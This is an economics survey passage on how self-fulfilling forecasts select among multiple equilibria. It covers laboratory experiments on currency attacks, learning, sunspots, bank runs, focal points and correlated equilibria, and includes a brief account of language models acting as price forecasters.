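Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, studied a game modelled on an attack on a currency. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions with 15 people in each. Participants chose between a safe option, which gave a fixed number of points, and a risky option, which gave Y points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y varied randomly between 10 and 90, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to succeed. In most sessions, it needed ten people when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60.

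In about half of the sessions, everyone saw Y. In the rest, each person saw a private number that could be up to 10 points above or below Y. People made ten decisions in each of 16 rounds. The safe option paid 20 points in eight rounds and 50 in the other eight.

Nearly everyone ended up using a cutoff, choosing the risky option when Y (or their private number) was above it. The table compares the average cutoffs in the most common version of the game with two predictions. The global-games prediction is for private numbers.

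| Safe option pays | Payoff dominance | Global games | Observed, public Y | Observed, private numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 66 | 53 | 57 |

Global games predicted the cutoff almost exactly when the safe option paid 20 and people had private numbers. When the safe option paid 50, people took the risk much more often than global games predict, and payoff dominance was more accurate. But payoff dominance can't explain why people took the risk more often when the risky option needed fewer participants. In two public sessions where it needed only six people at Y = 40, the average cutoff with a safe payoff of 20 fell from 38 to 26. Global games predict a fall, while payoff dominance predicts a cutoff of 20 in both cases.

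Heinemann and colleagues found that the cutoffs fit well with the simpler assumption that each person thinks every other person has a two-thirds chance of taking the risk. This gives cutoffs of 40 and 52. They warn that they chose the two-thirds figure after seeing the data, so the good fit isn't a fair test.

The public sessions also suggest that a forecaster can predict play in a game with several equilibria. With a safe payoff of 20, any cutoff from 20 to 76 could be an equilibrium when everyone sees Y. Yet in nine groups of new participants, the point at which the risky option began to succeed was always between about 33 and 48. In the ten groups with private numbers, where in theory there is only one equilibrium, it was between about 38 and 50. Someone who had watched a few groups could therefore have predicted the next one about equally well in either case.

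The order of play also affected behavior. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 used cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that began with 20. A safe payoff of 50 is worth giving up at higher values of Y, where the risky option needs fewer people, so those groups may have learned to trust one another before they faced the harder task. Because the researchers chose the order, natural differences in caution between groups are unlikely to explain the result.

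In an earlier experiment, Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter found that people reached the risk-dominant equilibrium whether their information was public or private. But in that game the risk-dominant choice also had the best guaranteed payoff, so people may have chosen it just to avoid a bad result.

A market can also change which outcome people expect. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) had people bid for the right to play a coordination game. Someone who pays more than the bad equilibrium would return presumably expects a better one. Everyone can see the price and infer that the other players expect this too, which helps them choose an equilibrium.

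### Working it out or learning it

Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, tested whether people reach an equilibrium by reasoning or by learning. Their markets resemble the farmers' market and have only one equilibrium each, so they test which equilibria people can reach and not which of several they select. In each market, three people forecast the price for 50 rounds, and more accurate forecasts earned more money. Everyone knew that the price would be

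60 − s × (average forecast),

plus a small random shock. The researchers set s, the strength of the response, at 0.5, 0.9, 2 or 4.

Guesnerie's condition for deducing the price, that s is below 1, assumes many farmers. With three forecasters, s only has to be below 3, because each forecaster knows her own forecast, which makes up a third of the average. If s is 2 and a forecaster expects the other two to forecast one point too high, her best forecast is 0.8 points too low, so errors shrink with each step of reasoning. If s is 4, her best forecast is 1.14 points too low, so errors grow. People who learn by averaging past prices should reach the equilibrium in all four cases.

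Bao and Duffy also ran markets with a single forecaster, who did not have to consider other people's forecasts. They counted a market as settled once the average forecast came within 3 points of the equilibrium and stayed there.

| Strength of response, s | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three that settled | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 11 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| Average rounds needed | 2.1 | 7.1 | 17.3 | 40.9 |
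| Single forecasters who settled | 14 of 14 | 12 of 12 | 13 of 13 | 14 of 14 |
| Average rounds needed | 4.4 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 5.5 |

(The average of 40.9 counts a group that never settled as taking 51 rounds.)

When s was 4, people forecasting alone settled within six rounds on average, so the calculation wasn't too hard for them. Most groups failed because their members couldn't be sure what the others would forecast, which is the danger Guesnerie's test is meant to detect. Simple learning doesn't explain the failures, because a group that always forecast the average of past prices would have settled after about six rounds.

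But people didn't deduce the equilibrium as fully as the theory of reasoning requires. If they had, all 31 groups with s below 3 would have settled in the first round, but only 5 did. From individual forecasts, Bao and Duffy classified most people as learners or reasoners, in roughly equal numbers. *Adaptive vs. Eductive Learning* (2014), an earlier draft of their article, called learning the better predictor of whether a market settles. The published article no longer makes that claim, and includes the markets with s = 4 that a referee had recommended.

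### Many equilibria and no reason to prefer one

*Learning to Believe in Simple Equilibria in a Complex OLG Economy* (Arifovic, Hommes and Salle, 2016; journal version 2019) reports the experiment with the largest choice of equilibria. In its overlapping-generations (OLG) economy, as in Samuelson's model of money, young people sell some of their goods for money and spend it when they are old. In most versions, they save more when they expect prices to rise, because their savings will buy less. This extra saving keeps today's price low, while low expected prices have the opposite effect. So forecasts of a constant price, or of one that alternates between high and low, can stay accurate forever. In some versions, so can forecasts of cycles with three or more steps, or of paths that never repeat.

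Learning theory doesn't narrow down which equilibrium people will reach, because each of these cycles is stable if people use a suitable learning rule. Payoffs didn't narrow it down either in 20 of the economies, where groups of six people forecast the price for 50 or 100 rounds and earned money only for accuracy. A perfect forecast paid the same in every equilibrium, so the participants were like a rating agency with no money in the bank it rates.

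Groups settled only on a constant price or a two-step cycle, even in a version where a three-step cycle was the only equilibrium that passed the strong test of E-stability. The two-step cycle became more common as the constant price became less stable. Arifovic and colleagues conclude that people forecast with simple rules, looking back only one or two periods, so they never find the more complicated cycles.

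In another 28 economies, people chose how much to save instead of forecasting the price. Groups without training always settled near the constant price, even when it was unstable according to learning theory. The researchers trained other groups by having each person play the first ten rounds with computerised players that followed the two-step cycle. Some of these groups kept alternating afterwards, though with smaller swings.

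*Learning in a complex world*, a follow-up by Hommes, Huber and colleagues (2024), used versions of the economy in which prices could behave chaotically. Prices again converged to a constant or a two-step cycle. These experiments support McCallum's guess that people settle on simple forecasts, but this tendency doesn't help to choose among the bank's three forecasts.

### Language models as forecasters

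Researchers have also put language models in the forecasters' seats. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated an experiment from 2009 in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds. In one type of market, a higher average forecast raises the price:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3), plus a small random shock.

In one type of experiment, a higher forecast raises the price. The only equilibrium is 60, but other forecasts are almost self-fulfilling. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 69.5, and they earn more than 99% of the maximum. In the other type, a higher forecast lowers the price. The equilibrium is again 60, but if everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 50.5 and they earn nothing.

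In the second type of market, groups of people usually settled within ten rounds, while groups of GPT-4 copies took 10 to 15 and groups of GPT-3.5 copies took about 25. In the first type, some human groups kept swinging around the equilibrium, and one stayed slightly above it. GPT-4 groups quickly settled slightly above it, while GPT-3.5 groups produced long bubbles. One of these bubbles began to burst when a copy lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it had predicted a further rise in its written reasoning. The researchers had set the models to give fairly random answers, and they attribute the lower forecast to that randomness.

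Like people, both models followed trends in the first type of market but not in the second. Their forecasting rules varied less than people's. The results also depended on the set-up; GPT-4 settled when its instructions included at least three of its own previous answers, but not when they included only one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion from a market in which models traded an asset and forecast its price up to ten periods ahead.

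Neither test shows which forecast a group of models would select if several were accurate. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) came closer. They repeatedly paired language models at random and rewarded a pair when both picked the same name from a list, whichever name it was. Whole populations came to agree on one name, as groups of people do in similar games. But they agreed on some names more often than others, even when individual models had shown no preference at the start. People given the same list might therefore settle on a different name.

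### Small stakes, small groups and students

Participants in Frankfurt earned about 17 to 22 euros from the currency game, and Bao and Duffy's forecasters could earn at most 25. A depositor in a bank run might lose her savings. Larger stakes could make people cautious enough to choose the safer equilibrium, or make them think harder about the better one. None of these experiments compares small stakes with large ones, so they don't show which would happen.

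It is also unclear how to extend the results to thousands of depositors. When everyone has to cooperate, as in the game with numbers from 1 to 7, adding people makes the best outcome much harder to reach. A bank is more like the currency game because it can usually survive a few withdrawals. But nobody in that game had to coordinate with more than 14 others, and most of the players were undergraduates in business or economics, who may find a sensible cutoff more easily than the average depositor.

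Practice may matter even more. In the first round of the currency game, only about 11 of the 15 people in a typical group used a consistent cutoff and avoided choices that were certain to be worse. About 13 did after one round of feedback, which depositors in their first bank run don't get.

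## Random public signals that coordinate expectations

None of the criteria so far has settled whether the agency in the running example will publish 0.1 or 0.8. A coin could settle it. Suppose the agency tosses one in public every January, then publishes 0.1 after heads and 0.8 after tails. After heads, depositors stay calm and 10% of the banks fail. After tails, they panic and 80% fail. Every forecast is accurate. A statistician who studied the records would correctly conclude that the coin predicts bank failures, even though it has nothing to do with banks. (A computer program that picked its forecast with a random number would get the same results.)

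If the coin is fair, an average of 45% of the banks fail over many years. But if the agency published 0.45 every year instead of tossing the coin, 45.6% would fail, so the average of the two accurate forecasts isn't accurate. Even without a forecast from the agency, depositors will panic after tails if each expects the others to.

Economists call a signal like this a sunspot. It is random, everyone can see it, and it has no effect on anyone's wealth, tastes or technology, so it can affect outcomes only because people expect it to. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain business cycles by the cycle of dark spots on the sun. As the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *They Called It a Sunspot* points out, Jevons thought the sun changed the weather and therefore the harvest, which would make his sunspots an ordinary cause. Karl Shell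 borrowed the word in 1977 for a completely arbitrary variable.

According to *Sunspot Equilibrium* (Shell, 2007), Costas Azariadis developed the idea further in 1981 by adding sunspots to a model in which people work when young and spend their savings when old. If people work less when they expect their earnings to buy more, the economy can fluctuate with the signal forever, even though everyone is rational and nothing else changes.

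### When a coin can matter

In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) ask which markets are unaffected by such signals. Suppose two farmers will have 20 tonnes of wheat between them however a coin lands. One will have 12 tonnes after heads and 8 after tails, and the other will have the reverse. If both dislike risk and agree that the coin is fair, both would rather have 10 tonnes for certain. They can arrange this before the toss by promising each other that whoever gets 12 tonnes will hand over 2. The coin then affects neither of them. Cass and Shell prove the same result for competitive markets in general, provided that everyone can trade such promises in advance and everyone agrees on the odds.

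If people disagree about the odds, they will bet on the coin, and the toss will matter because some of them win. It can also matter if some people can't trade beforehand. In Cass and Shell's model, one generation is born after the toss, too late to buy insurance. If nobody could insure, the coin could only select among outcomes that were already possible without it. But when only the older generation can trade, older people's bets can leave them richer or poorer by the time the two generations meet. This can change prices, so the coin can produce outcomes that the economy couldn't reach without it. Cass and Shell give an example with only one equilibrium when people ignore the coin and at least one more when they follow it.

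The immunity result doesn't apply to the bank, because depositors affect one another directly by withdrawing, not just through prices. They also can't insure one another against a run, because a run makes them poorer as a group. The two depositors with 100 dollars each get 220 dollars between them if they stay and 150 if they run.

A random signal can explain why people deposit money in a bank that might suffer a run. If the two depositors were sure that there would be a run, each would expect to end up with 75 dollars and would keep their 100 dollars at home, so the bank would have no deposits and no run could happen. But if they expect a run only when some public signal turns out badly, which happens with probability q, each ends up with 110 − 35q dollars on average. That is more than 100 as long as q is below about 29%. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, whose 1983 model is the standard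 account of bank runs, suggested that a sunspot might start them. Shell reports that he and James Peck later confirmed this in a formal model. The best contract a bank can offer leaves depositors exposed to runs when the chance of a run is small, and prevents runs when that chance is large.

### Lotteries and wandering paths

The agency's coin is a lottery over fixed points. It needs at least two accurate forecasts to choose from, and each would be just as accurate without the toss. Other sunspots don't need multiple fixed points. In the earlier inflation example with a weak central bank (φ = 0.5), only one constant forecast is accurate, but a coin can keep moving the economy from one bounded path to another. Farmer and Woodford (1997) build sunspot equilibria by randomising over paths in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies and the Business Cycle*.

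The same thing can happen near 0.4 in the version of the running example where this year's failure rate is f(next year's expected rate). Suppose a lamp outside the central bank is either red or green, and each year it has a 4% chance of changing colour. The following forecasts are then accurate:

| Colour of the lamp | Failure rate this year | Expected rate next year |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 51.7% | 50.5% |
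| Green | 20.5% | 21.7% |

While the lamp is red, depositors expect next year's rate to be 51.7% if the lamp stays red and 20.5% if it changes. The probability-weighted average is 50.5%, and f(0.505) is 0.517. Neither 51.7% nor 20.5% is a fixed point of f, so the lamp adds two figures to the bank's three accurate forecasts instead of selecting among them. These two figures can be accurate only because the lamp might change.

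Shell complains that popular accounts often describe every sunspot equilibrium as a lottery, when most are not. If a lamp were certain to change colour every year, it would produce a regular two-step cycle that people could follow with a calendar. Azariadis and Guesnerie (1986) study the connection between random signals and regular cycles in *Sunspots and Cycles*.

### Learning to believe in a coin

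All of this assumes that depositors already believe in the signal. They could come to believe in it if the agency keeps separate records for heads years and tails years. After heads it publishes the failure rate from the last heads year, and after tails the rate from the last tails year. Suppose its starting forecasts are, by chance, 0.39 for heads and 0.41 for tails. After twenty more years of each kind, they are about 0.31 and 0.50, and they eventually reach 0.1 and 0.8, which are both accurate. But if the agency starts with 0.30 and 0.35, both forecasts fall to 0.1, and the coin no longer helps predict bank failures.

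Sunspots around a single steady state are harder to learn. In the lamp example, depositors' estimates for both colours rise to 0.8 if both start slightly too high, and fall to 0.1 if both start slightly too low. Coin-driven inflation is also hard to learn, because learning moves people's estimates away from the target when φ is 0.5.

People can learn to rely on a random signal when higher expectations lower the outcome. Suppose a price is normally 10 dollars, and this year's price falls by 1.25 dollars for every dollar that people add to their forecast for next year. A lamp is either red or green, and has a 90% chance of changing colour each year. If people expect a price of 11 dollars in red years and 9 dollars in green years, then in a red year their average forecast for next year is 9.20 dollars. That is 80 cents below normal, so this year's price is a dollar above normal, or 11 dollars,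 as they expected. Cautious learners would correct an error about the average price, because overestimating it, for example, pushes the actual price below normal. But their belief about the lamp would keep coming true. If the lamp has a 95% chance of changing, the price in a red year is 11.125 dollars. The difference between red and green years is then larger than people expected, so their belief in the lamp grows stronger.

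In *Learning to Believe in Sunspots* (1990), Michael Woodford proved that people who start with almost no belief in a random public signal can end up in an equilibrium where prices depend on it. His proof is for an economy in which overlapping generations save by holding money. The difference between the prices people expect under different values of the signal grows at first, but the curvature of their responses eventually stops the growth.

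George Evans and Bruce McGough later found that whether people learn a sunspot equilibrium can depend on the forecasting rule they use. People could forecast from the colour of the lamp, or from last year's price and a fresh random shock. Both rules can describe the same equilibrium, but learning may reach it with the first rule and not the second. Evans and McGough also found that people usually can't learn the sunspots in a well-known family of business-cycle models. This is a problem for those models because, as Shell recounts, Roger Farmer and Jang-Ting Guo had matched the main facts of the business cycle in 1994 with a model in which sunspots were the only source of randomness.

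### Random signals in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people follow signals that they know to be irrelevant. In the first such experiment, *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*, Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993) created an economy of overlapping generations in which a square blinked on participants' screens. During a training period, a real condition of the economy alternated between high and low in time with the square. The researchers then held that condition fixed, but people kept reacting to the square. Such price cycles appeared only in groups that had first experienced real ones, so the experiment showed that people can continue a habit, but did not show that they would adopt an irrelevant signal without training.

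In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) used announcements that forecast the price in a market with two equilibrium prices. Some traders did better at the high price and others at the low one, so the group had no shared reason to prefer either. Traders coordinated on the announcements, but only when they understood the words the same way. "Heads" and "tails" would therefore be poor signals, because heads doesn't suggest a low failure rate until someone gives it that meaning.

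The announcements always determined the price in a call market, where people submit bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, but only occasionally in a double auction, where traders could watch the bids and offers come in. A likely reason is that traders who can see what others are doing have less need for a signal to help them guess.

Arifovic and Jiang (2019), in *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals*, ran the experiment closest to the running example. An earlier draft (2014), which borrows the title of Cass and Shell's article, describes the design in detail. Ten people each had one experimental dollar in a bank and decided whether to withdraw it or wait. In one version, the bank promised 1.54 dollars to everyone who withdrew, then doubled whatever was left and divided it among those who waited. Each person got 2 dollars if everybody waited and 1 dollar if everybody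 withdrew. Waiting paid more than withdrawing if fewer than three people withdrew.

Before each decision, everyone saw a forecast that either three or more people would withdraw or three or fewer would. Participants had read in the instructions that a computer generated these forecasts at random and that the experimenter knew no better than they did what would happen. Each group played six practice rounds, in which the researchers had set the number of withdrawals so that the forecasts came true, and then 50 regular rounds. The forecast stayed the same from one round to the next about 80% of the time.

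Arifovic and Jiang varied the amount promised to people who withdrew, which changed how many people had to wait to make waiting more profitable than withdrawing. They ran six groups in each version of the experiment.

| Share who must wait for waiting to pay | 20% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average withdrawals after a low forecast | 0.2 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Average withdrawals after a high forecast | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
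| Groups that followed the forecasts throughout | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

When waiting was fairly safe, hardly anyone withdrew, even after a forecast that many would. When waiting was very risky, nearly everyone eventually withdrew. The random forecasts determined what happened only in the middle version. In the four groups that followed them throughout, the average number of people who withdrew ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 after a low forecast and from 7.8 to 8.5 after a high one. The other two groups followed the forecasts for the first 20 to 26 rounds, but too few people trusted the low forecasts for waiting to be worthwhile, and both groups ended in permanent runs.

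This result fits the earlier criteria. In the 20% version, waiting is both payoff dominant and risk dominant, so people have little doubt about what others will do. In the other two versions, waiting is still payoff dominant but withdrawing is risk dominant. At 90% the risk clearly outweighs the gain, while at 70% people can reasonably disagree. *Sunspots in Global Games* also interprets the experiment this way, as evidence that random signals work in games where different groups would otherwise reach different equilibria. The two depositors with 100 dollars each seem to be close to the 70% version, because each should stay only if she thinks the other is more than 71% likely to stay.

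The practice rounds leave some doubt, because they taught people that the forecasts came true. *The power of sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2019) removed this training. Two randomly matched people each picked a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Any two matching numbers paid the same. According to the 2017 draft, the safest choice was 50, since it could never be more than 50 away from the other person's number. When both saw the same random signal, either 0 or 100, people learned to pick that number without being taught to.

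People sometimes followed private signals as well, which is harder to justify. Suppose each person privately sees either 0 or 100, and the two signals agree 90% of the time. If the other person always picks the number they see, someone who sees 100 should pick 90, because the other's number will be 100 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. If both reason this way, the best choice after seeing 100 falls to 82, then 75.6, and so on toward 50. So private signals shouldn't affect choices in equilibrium, even if they almost always agree. Some groups with closely matched signals followed them anyway. When people had both kinds of signal, the public one had less influence than it did alone, and in some groups it had none.

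Forecasters' stake in the outcome may also affect how closely they follow a signal, since those paid only for accuracy have no reason to resist one that points to a bad outcome. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna tested an economy with three steady states, where firms earned larger profits in the higher ones. Groups often coordinated on the random announcements, though some settled at the high or low steady state instead. As Fehr and colleagues describe the results, people coordinated less well when they earned more in the better steady states than when their earnings didn't depend on which one they reached.

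### Which signal people will watch

A sunspot can explain almost any change in expectations after the fact. Suppose a country had bank failures in some of the past ten years, and a researcher looks for a signal that depositors might have been following. If she checks 1,024 unrelated events, each of which happens in about half of all years, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them happened in exactly the years when banks failed. The theory gives her no reason to reject that event as an explanation, because a sunspot isn't supposed to have any connection with banks.

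Real data rarely show whether a sunspot caused a crisis. Arifovic and Jiang explain that researchers usually estimate how much of a crisis economic conditions can account for, then attribute the rest to self-fulfilling expectations. For example, Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that such conditions explained American bank failures well in 1930 and 1931, but not a large rise in early 1933. The unexplained part might be panic, or it might reflect bad news about the banks that the researchers couldn't measure. The cause can be unclear even when there is a known public signal. In June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the bank IndyMac could survive, and some people blamed him for the run that followed. But the letter wasn't a sunspot if depositors took it as information about the bank, as they may have done.

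Sunspots also make the original selection problem larger. The agency starts with three accurate forecasts to choose from. If it uses a coin, it can assign any of the three to each side, so it has nine accurate rules, and with a six-sided die it has 729. Someone who says that the coin selects the forecast still has to explain why depositors watch the coin and not the die, and why tails means panic.

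Defenders can reply that the theory does predict when signals matter. If depositors respond weakly enough that the slope of f always stays below 1 in absolute value, only one forecast is accurate and a coin toss cannot change it. Arifovic and Jiang correctly predicted in advance which of their three banks would be vulnerable. The theory also explains why similar banks might survive one year and fail the next with no change in their loans.

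But in these experiments the researchers chose the signal, put it on everyone's screen and usually worded it as a forecast. Real depositors see many headlines, rumours and prices on the same day, and the experiment with private signals suggests that each signal has less influence when it competes with others. These experiments show that people may follow a random signal that is obvious to everyone when they are unsure what else to do. They provide much less evidence about which signal will become obvious, and without knowing that, nobody can predict whether the bank's depositors will expect 0.1 or 0.8.

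## Published forecasts as focal points

Depositors can coordinate on a published forecast of bank failures more easily than on a coin toss or a coloured lamp, because the forecast describes the outcome they are trying to guess. A depositor who reads that 80% of the banks will fail, and thinks other depositors have read it too, has a reason to expect withdrawals even if the agency that published the forecast knows no more about the banks than they do.

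The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of coordination in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Any other place would have worked if both had gone there, but Grand Central was a traditional meeting place, and people could expect one another to think of it. Economists call such an option a focal point. In another of Schelling's questions, three people had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order without communicating. Between 75% and 88% of the people in each role wrote ABC, so about 55% of randomly formed trios would have agreed on it. If everyone had picked an order at random, fewer than 3% of trios would have agreed on any order.

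Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested questions like these under controlled conditions. They compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who earned money for matching a partner. When asked to name a year, the first group gave scattered answers, while most of the second group named the current year. So people who wanted to match looked for an answer that others would also find obvious, rather than just giving their own favourite.

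Focal points are much weaker when people want slightly different things. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid pairs of people if they both chose the same building, either the Sears Tower, then Chicago's most famous skyscraper, or the AT&T Building. When both players earned the same amount from a match on either building, 90% of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two random players would match 82% of the time. In another version, one player earned very slightly more from a match on the Sears Tower and the other from a match on the AT&T Building. Only 60% of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower, which gives a match rate of 52%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. This is probably because, when the payments differ, people think more about who would prefer which building and less about the names.

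Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher monetary stakes led people to coordinate more often on the option with the obvious label when both players earned the same from a match, but had no effect when their payments differed.

The two depositors with 100 dollars each agree about which outcome is better, so this weakness is less of a threat to a forecast that both will stay. But each also has to know that the other has seen the forecast. Suppose the agency sends it by post, and anyone who doesn't open the letter withdraws her money. Both depositors open it, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other threw hers away unopened. Each then thinks the chance that the other will stay is at most 70%. She needs that chance to be at least 5/7, or about 71%, to stay herself, so both withdraw. If they had heard the same forecast while watching the news together, both could have stayed,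 even though they would have learned nothing more about the bank.

### One public forecast or several private ones

Sometimes a forecaster can do more for people by telling them different things. Suppose two market traders each order a small or a large load of strawberries without knowing what the other has ordered. If both order large loads, the price collapses and they earn nothing. Each trader's earnings, in hundreds of dollars, are:

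| | Rival orders small | Rival orders large |
|---|---|---|
| Order small | 6 | 2 |
| Order large | 7 | 0 |

If one trader expects the other to order small, she should order large, and vice versa. This gives two equilibria without randomness, and in each, one trader earns 7 and the other 2. If a forecaster tossed a coin to choose which of the two to publish, both traders would follow the forecast and each would earn 4.5 on average. In a third equilibrium, each trader orders small with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.67 on average. A forecaster could accurately publish that probability too. No published forecast can give both traders more than that, because a forecast that both would order small would lead both to order large.

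Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that private advice can do better. Suppose an adviser draws one of three cards at random. The first card reads "small" for both traders, the second reads "large" for one trader and "small" for the other, and the third swaps those two roles. Both traders know which cards are in the pack, but the adviser shows each trader only that trader's part of the drawn card.

- A trader who sees "large" knows that the other has seen "small". If the other follows the advice, ordering large pays 7 and ordering small pays 6.
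- A trader who sees "small" thinks the other is equally likely to have seen either word. Ordering small pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, while ordering large pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5.

Each trader therefore does best by following the advice if she expects the other to, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium. The adviser can use only recommendations that each trader does best to follow when the other follows hers, which limits what the adviser can achieve. Drawing "both small" more often raises average earnings, but if the adviser draws it more than half the time, a trader who sees "small" is so likely to face another small order that ordering large earns her more on average. If the adviser treats the traders alike, each can earn at most 5.25 on average.

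The adviser could replace her recommendations with forecasts, telling each trader the chance that the other will order small. That chance is 100% for a trader who would have seen "large" and 50% for one who would have seen "small". The traders would order just as they would have under the recommendations, and each forecast would be accurate for the person who received it. But the method works only if the forecasts stay private. If the adviser wrote both on a public board and both were 50%, the traders could tell that they were both about to order small, and both would switch to large.

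### When people follow advice

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with 192 people in a game of the same form. Each player chose to be cautious or bold. Two cautious players got 7 points each, and two bold players got nothing. If one was cautious and the other bold, the cautious player got 3 and the bold player got 9. People played 20 rounds with private recommendations and 20 without. The researchers announced in advance how often they would recommend each pair of actions. Theory predicts that players without recommendations will average about 5.4 points a round.

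| Recommended pairs | Points if all obey | Does obeying pay if others obey? | People obeyed | Expected if they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bold, one cautious | 6 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| The same, or both cautious | 6.33 | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| One bold, one cautious, or both bold | 4.8 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| Usually both cautious | 6.8 | No | 60% | 58% |

In the last row, everyone would have earned more if all had followed the recommendations, but people soon learned they could do better by being bold against a cautious partner. Over the final five rounds, they followed the recommendations only 51% of the time. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only when these form a correlated equilibrium and also earn them more than playing without them. Even then, average earnings barely rose, from 5.39 points a round without recommendations to 5.65 and 5.44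 in the first two rows.

This isn't true in general. In Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, people often followed forecasts of a bank run, even though a run makes all depositors worse off. One difference is how much a person can lose by ignoring the forecast. In the third row of the table, a player who disobeyed advice to be bold gave up only a third of a point on average if her partner obeyed, compared with two points in the first two rows. A depositor who stays while others run can lose half her money. Arifovic and Jiang also showed everyone the same forecast on screen, so people had less reason to doubt that others had seen it.

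Doubts about whether others will follow their recommendations seem to explain much of the disobedience. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) found that people playing a similar game followed private recommendations roughly 80% of the time overall, but were reluctant to follow certain ones. They obeyed more often when they played against computers that always did as recommended.

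People are also less likely to follow advice that favours someone else. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) reports an experiment with 288 people in Istanbul. They played in pairs and earned money only if one player chose A and the other chose B, and the one who chose A earned more. A computer randomly recommended A to one player and B to the other. About nine in ten people followed a recommendation to choose A. When the recommendation was B, 84% followed it if the two payments were 10 and 7 lira, but only 41% did if they were 13 lira and 1.

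Anbarcı and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of earning less than their partner, which leads some to give up a lira so that both get nothing. Self-interest may also explain part of it. When the payments are 13 and 1, a player who sees B should obey only if she thinks her partner has more than a 13/14 chance, or about 93%, of choosing A. Only 92% of partners did, so disobeying paid slightly more on average. A few careless or suspicious people can therefore make a very unequal recommendation fail even if nobody cares about fairness. Schelling thought people would accept considerable inequality, and gave the example of a white line painted well off the centre of a road, which drivers on the narrow side would still obey.

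An adviser's motives also matter. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber gave one player private information about an investment that often benefited her more than the other players. People were more likely to follow her recommendations if she had earlier declined to recommend investing when she could have profited from it. An agency with no money in the bank may find it easier to gain such trust, but it also has less to lose if depositors coordinate on a run.

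### More influence than its accuracy justifies

Most forecasts contain some information, so people can respond to them to learn something as well as to match one another. Morris and Shin (2002) study the two motives together in *Social Value of Public Information*. Suppose many shopkeepers are deciding how much to raise their prices. Each gives equal weight to matching the true rise in costs and staying close to the other shops. A public forecast puts the rise in costs at 6%, while one shopkeeper's own records suggest 3%. If the two sources are equally precise, her best estimate is 4.5%, halfway between them.

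If she cared only about costs, she would choose 4.5%. But the other shopkeepers have seen the same forecast. If each of them chooses their own best estimate, their increases will depend half on the published 6% and half on their own records, which she expects to average 4.5%. She therefore expects an average increase of 5.25%, and her best choice is halfway between that and 4.5%, or 4.875%. That choice puts 62.5% of the weight on the public forecast. The others can reason the same way, which raises the weight to 65.6%, then 66.4%, and eventually to 2/3, so she raises her prices by 5%.

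In general, the equilibrium weight on the public forecast is

A / [A + B(1 − r)],

where A is the precision of the public forecast (one divided by the variance of its error), B is the precision of each person's private information, and r is the weight on matching others. With A equal to B and r at 0.5, this gives 2/3. With r at 0.9, it gives 91%, although the forecast is still no more accurate than anyone's private information.

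This model has only one equilibrium, so the forecast doesn't select among several. It still pulls everyone toward the published figure and makes errors in that figure more harmful. If the figure is one point too high, the average price increase is 2/3 of a point too high instead of half a point. Morris and Shin report that Australia began publishing its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because errors in the monthly figures were making financial markets too volatile.

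They also found that a more precise public forecast can leave people's choices further from the truth. Suppose r is 0.75 and the public forecast is only a twentieth as precise as private information. People should almost ignore it, but they give it a weight of 1/6 because they expect others to use it. Their average squared error is then 25% larger than it would be without the public forecast.

Svensson argued in a reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, that such cases are very special. Greater precision does harm only if r is above 0.5 and the public forecast is less than an eighth as precise as private information. At that threshold, the forecast's typical error is nearly three times as large. Publishing a forecast is worse than publishing nothing only if the forecast is less precise than private information. With equal precision and r at 0.5, publication reduces the average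 squared error by 44%, close to the 50% reduction people would get from weighting both sources optimally.

Morris, Shin and Tong replied, again under the same title, and described the disagreement as being about the size of the effect. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publication becomes considerably stronger if a central bank can also act on the economy directly. The bank can then use what it knows without announcing it, which a rating agency usually cannot do.

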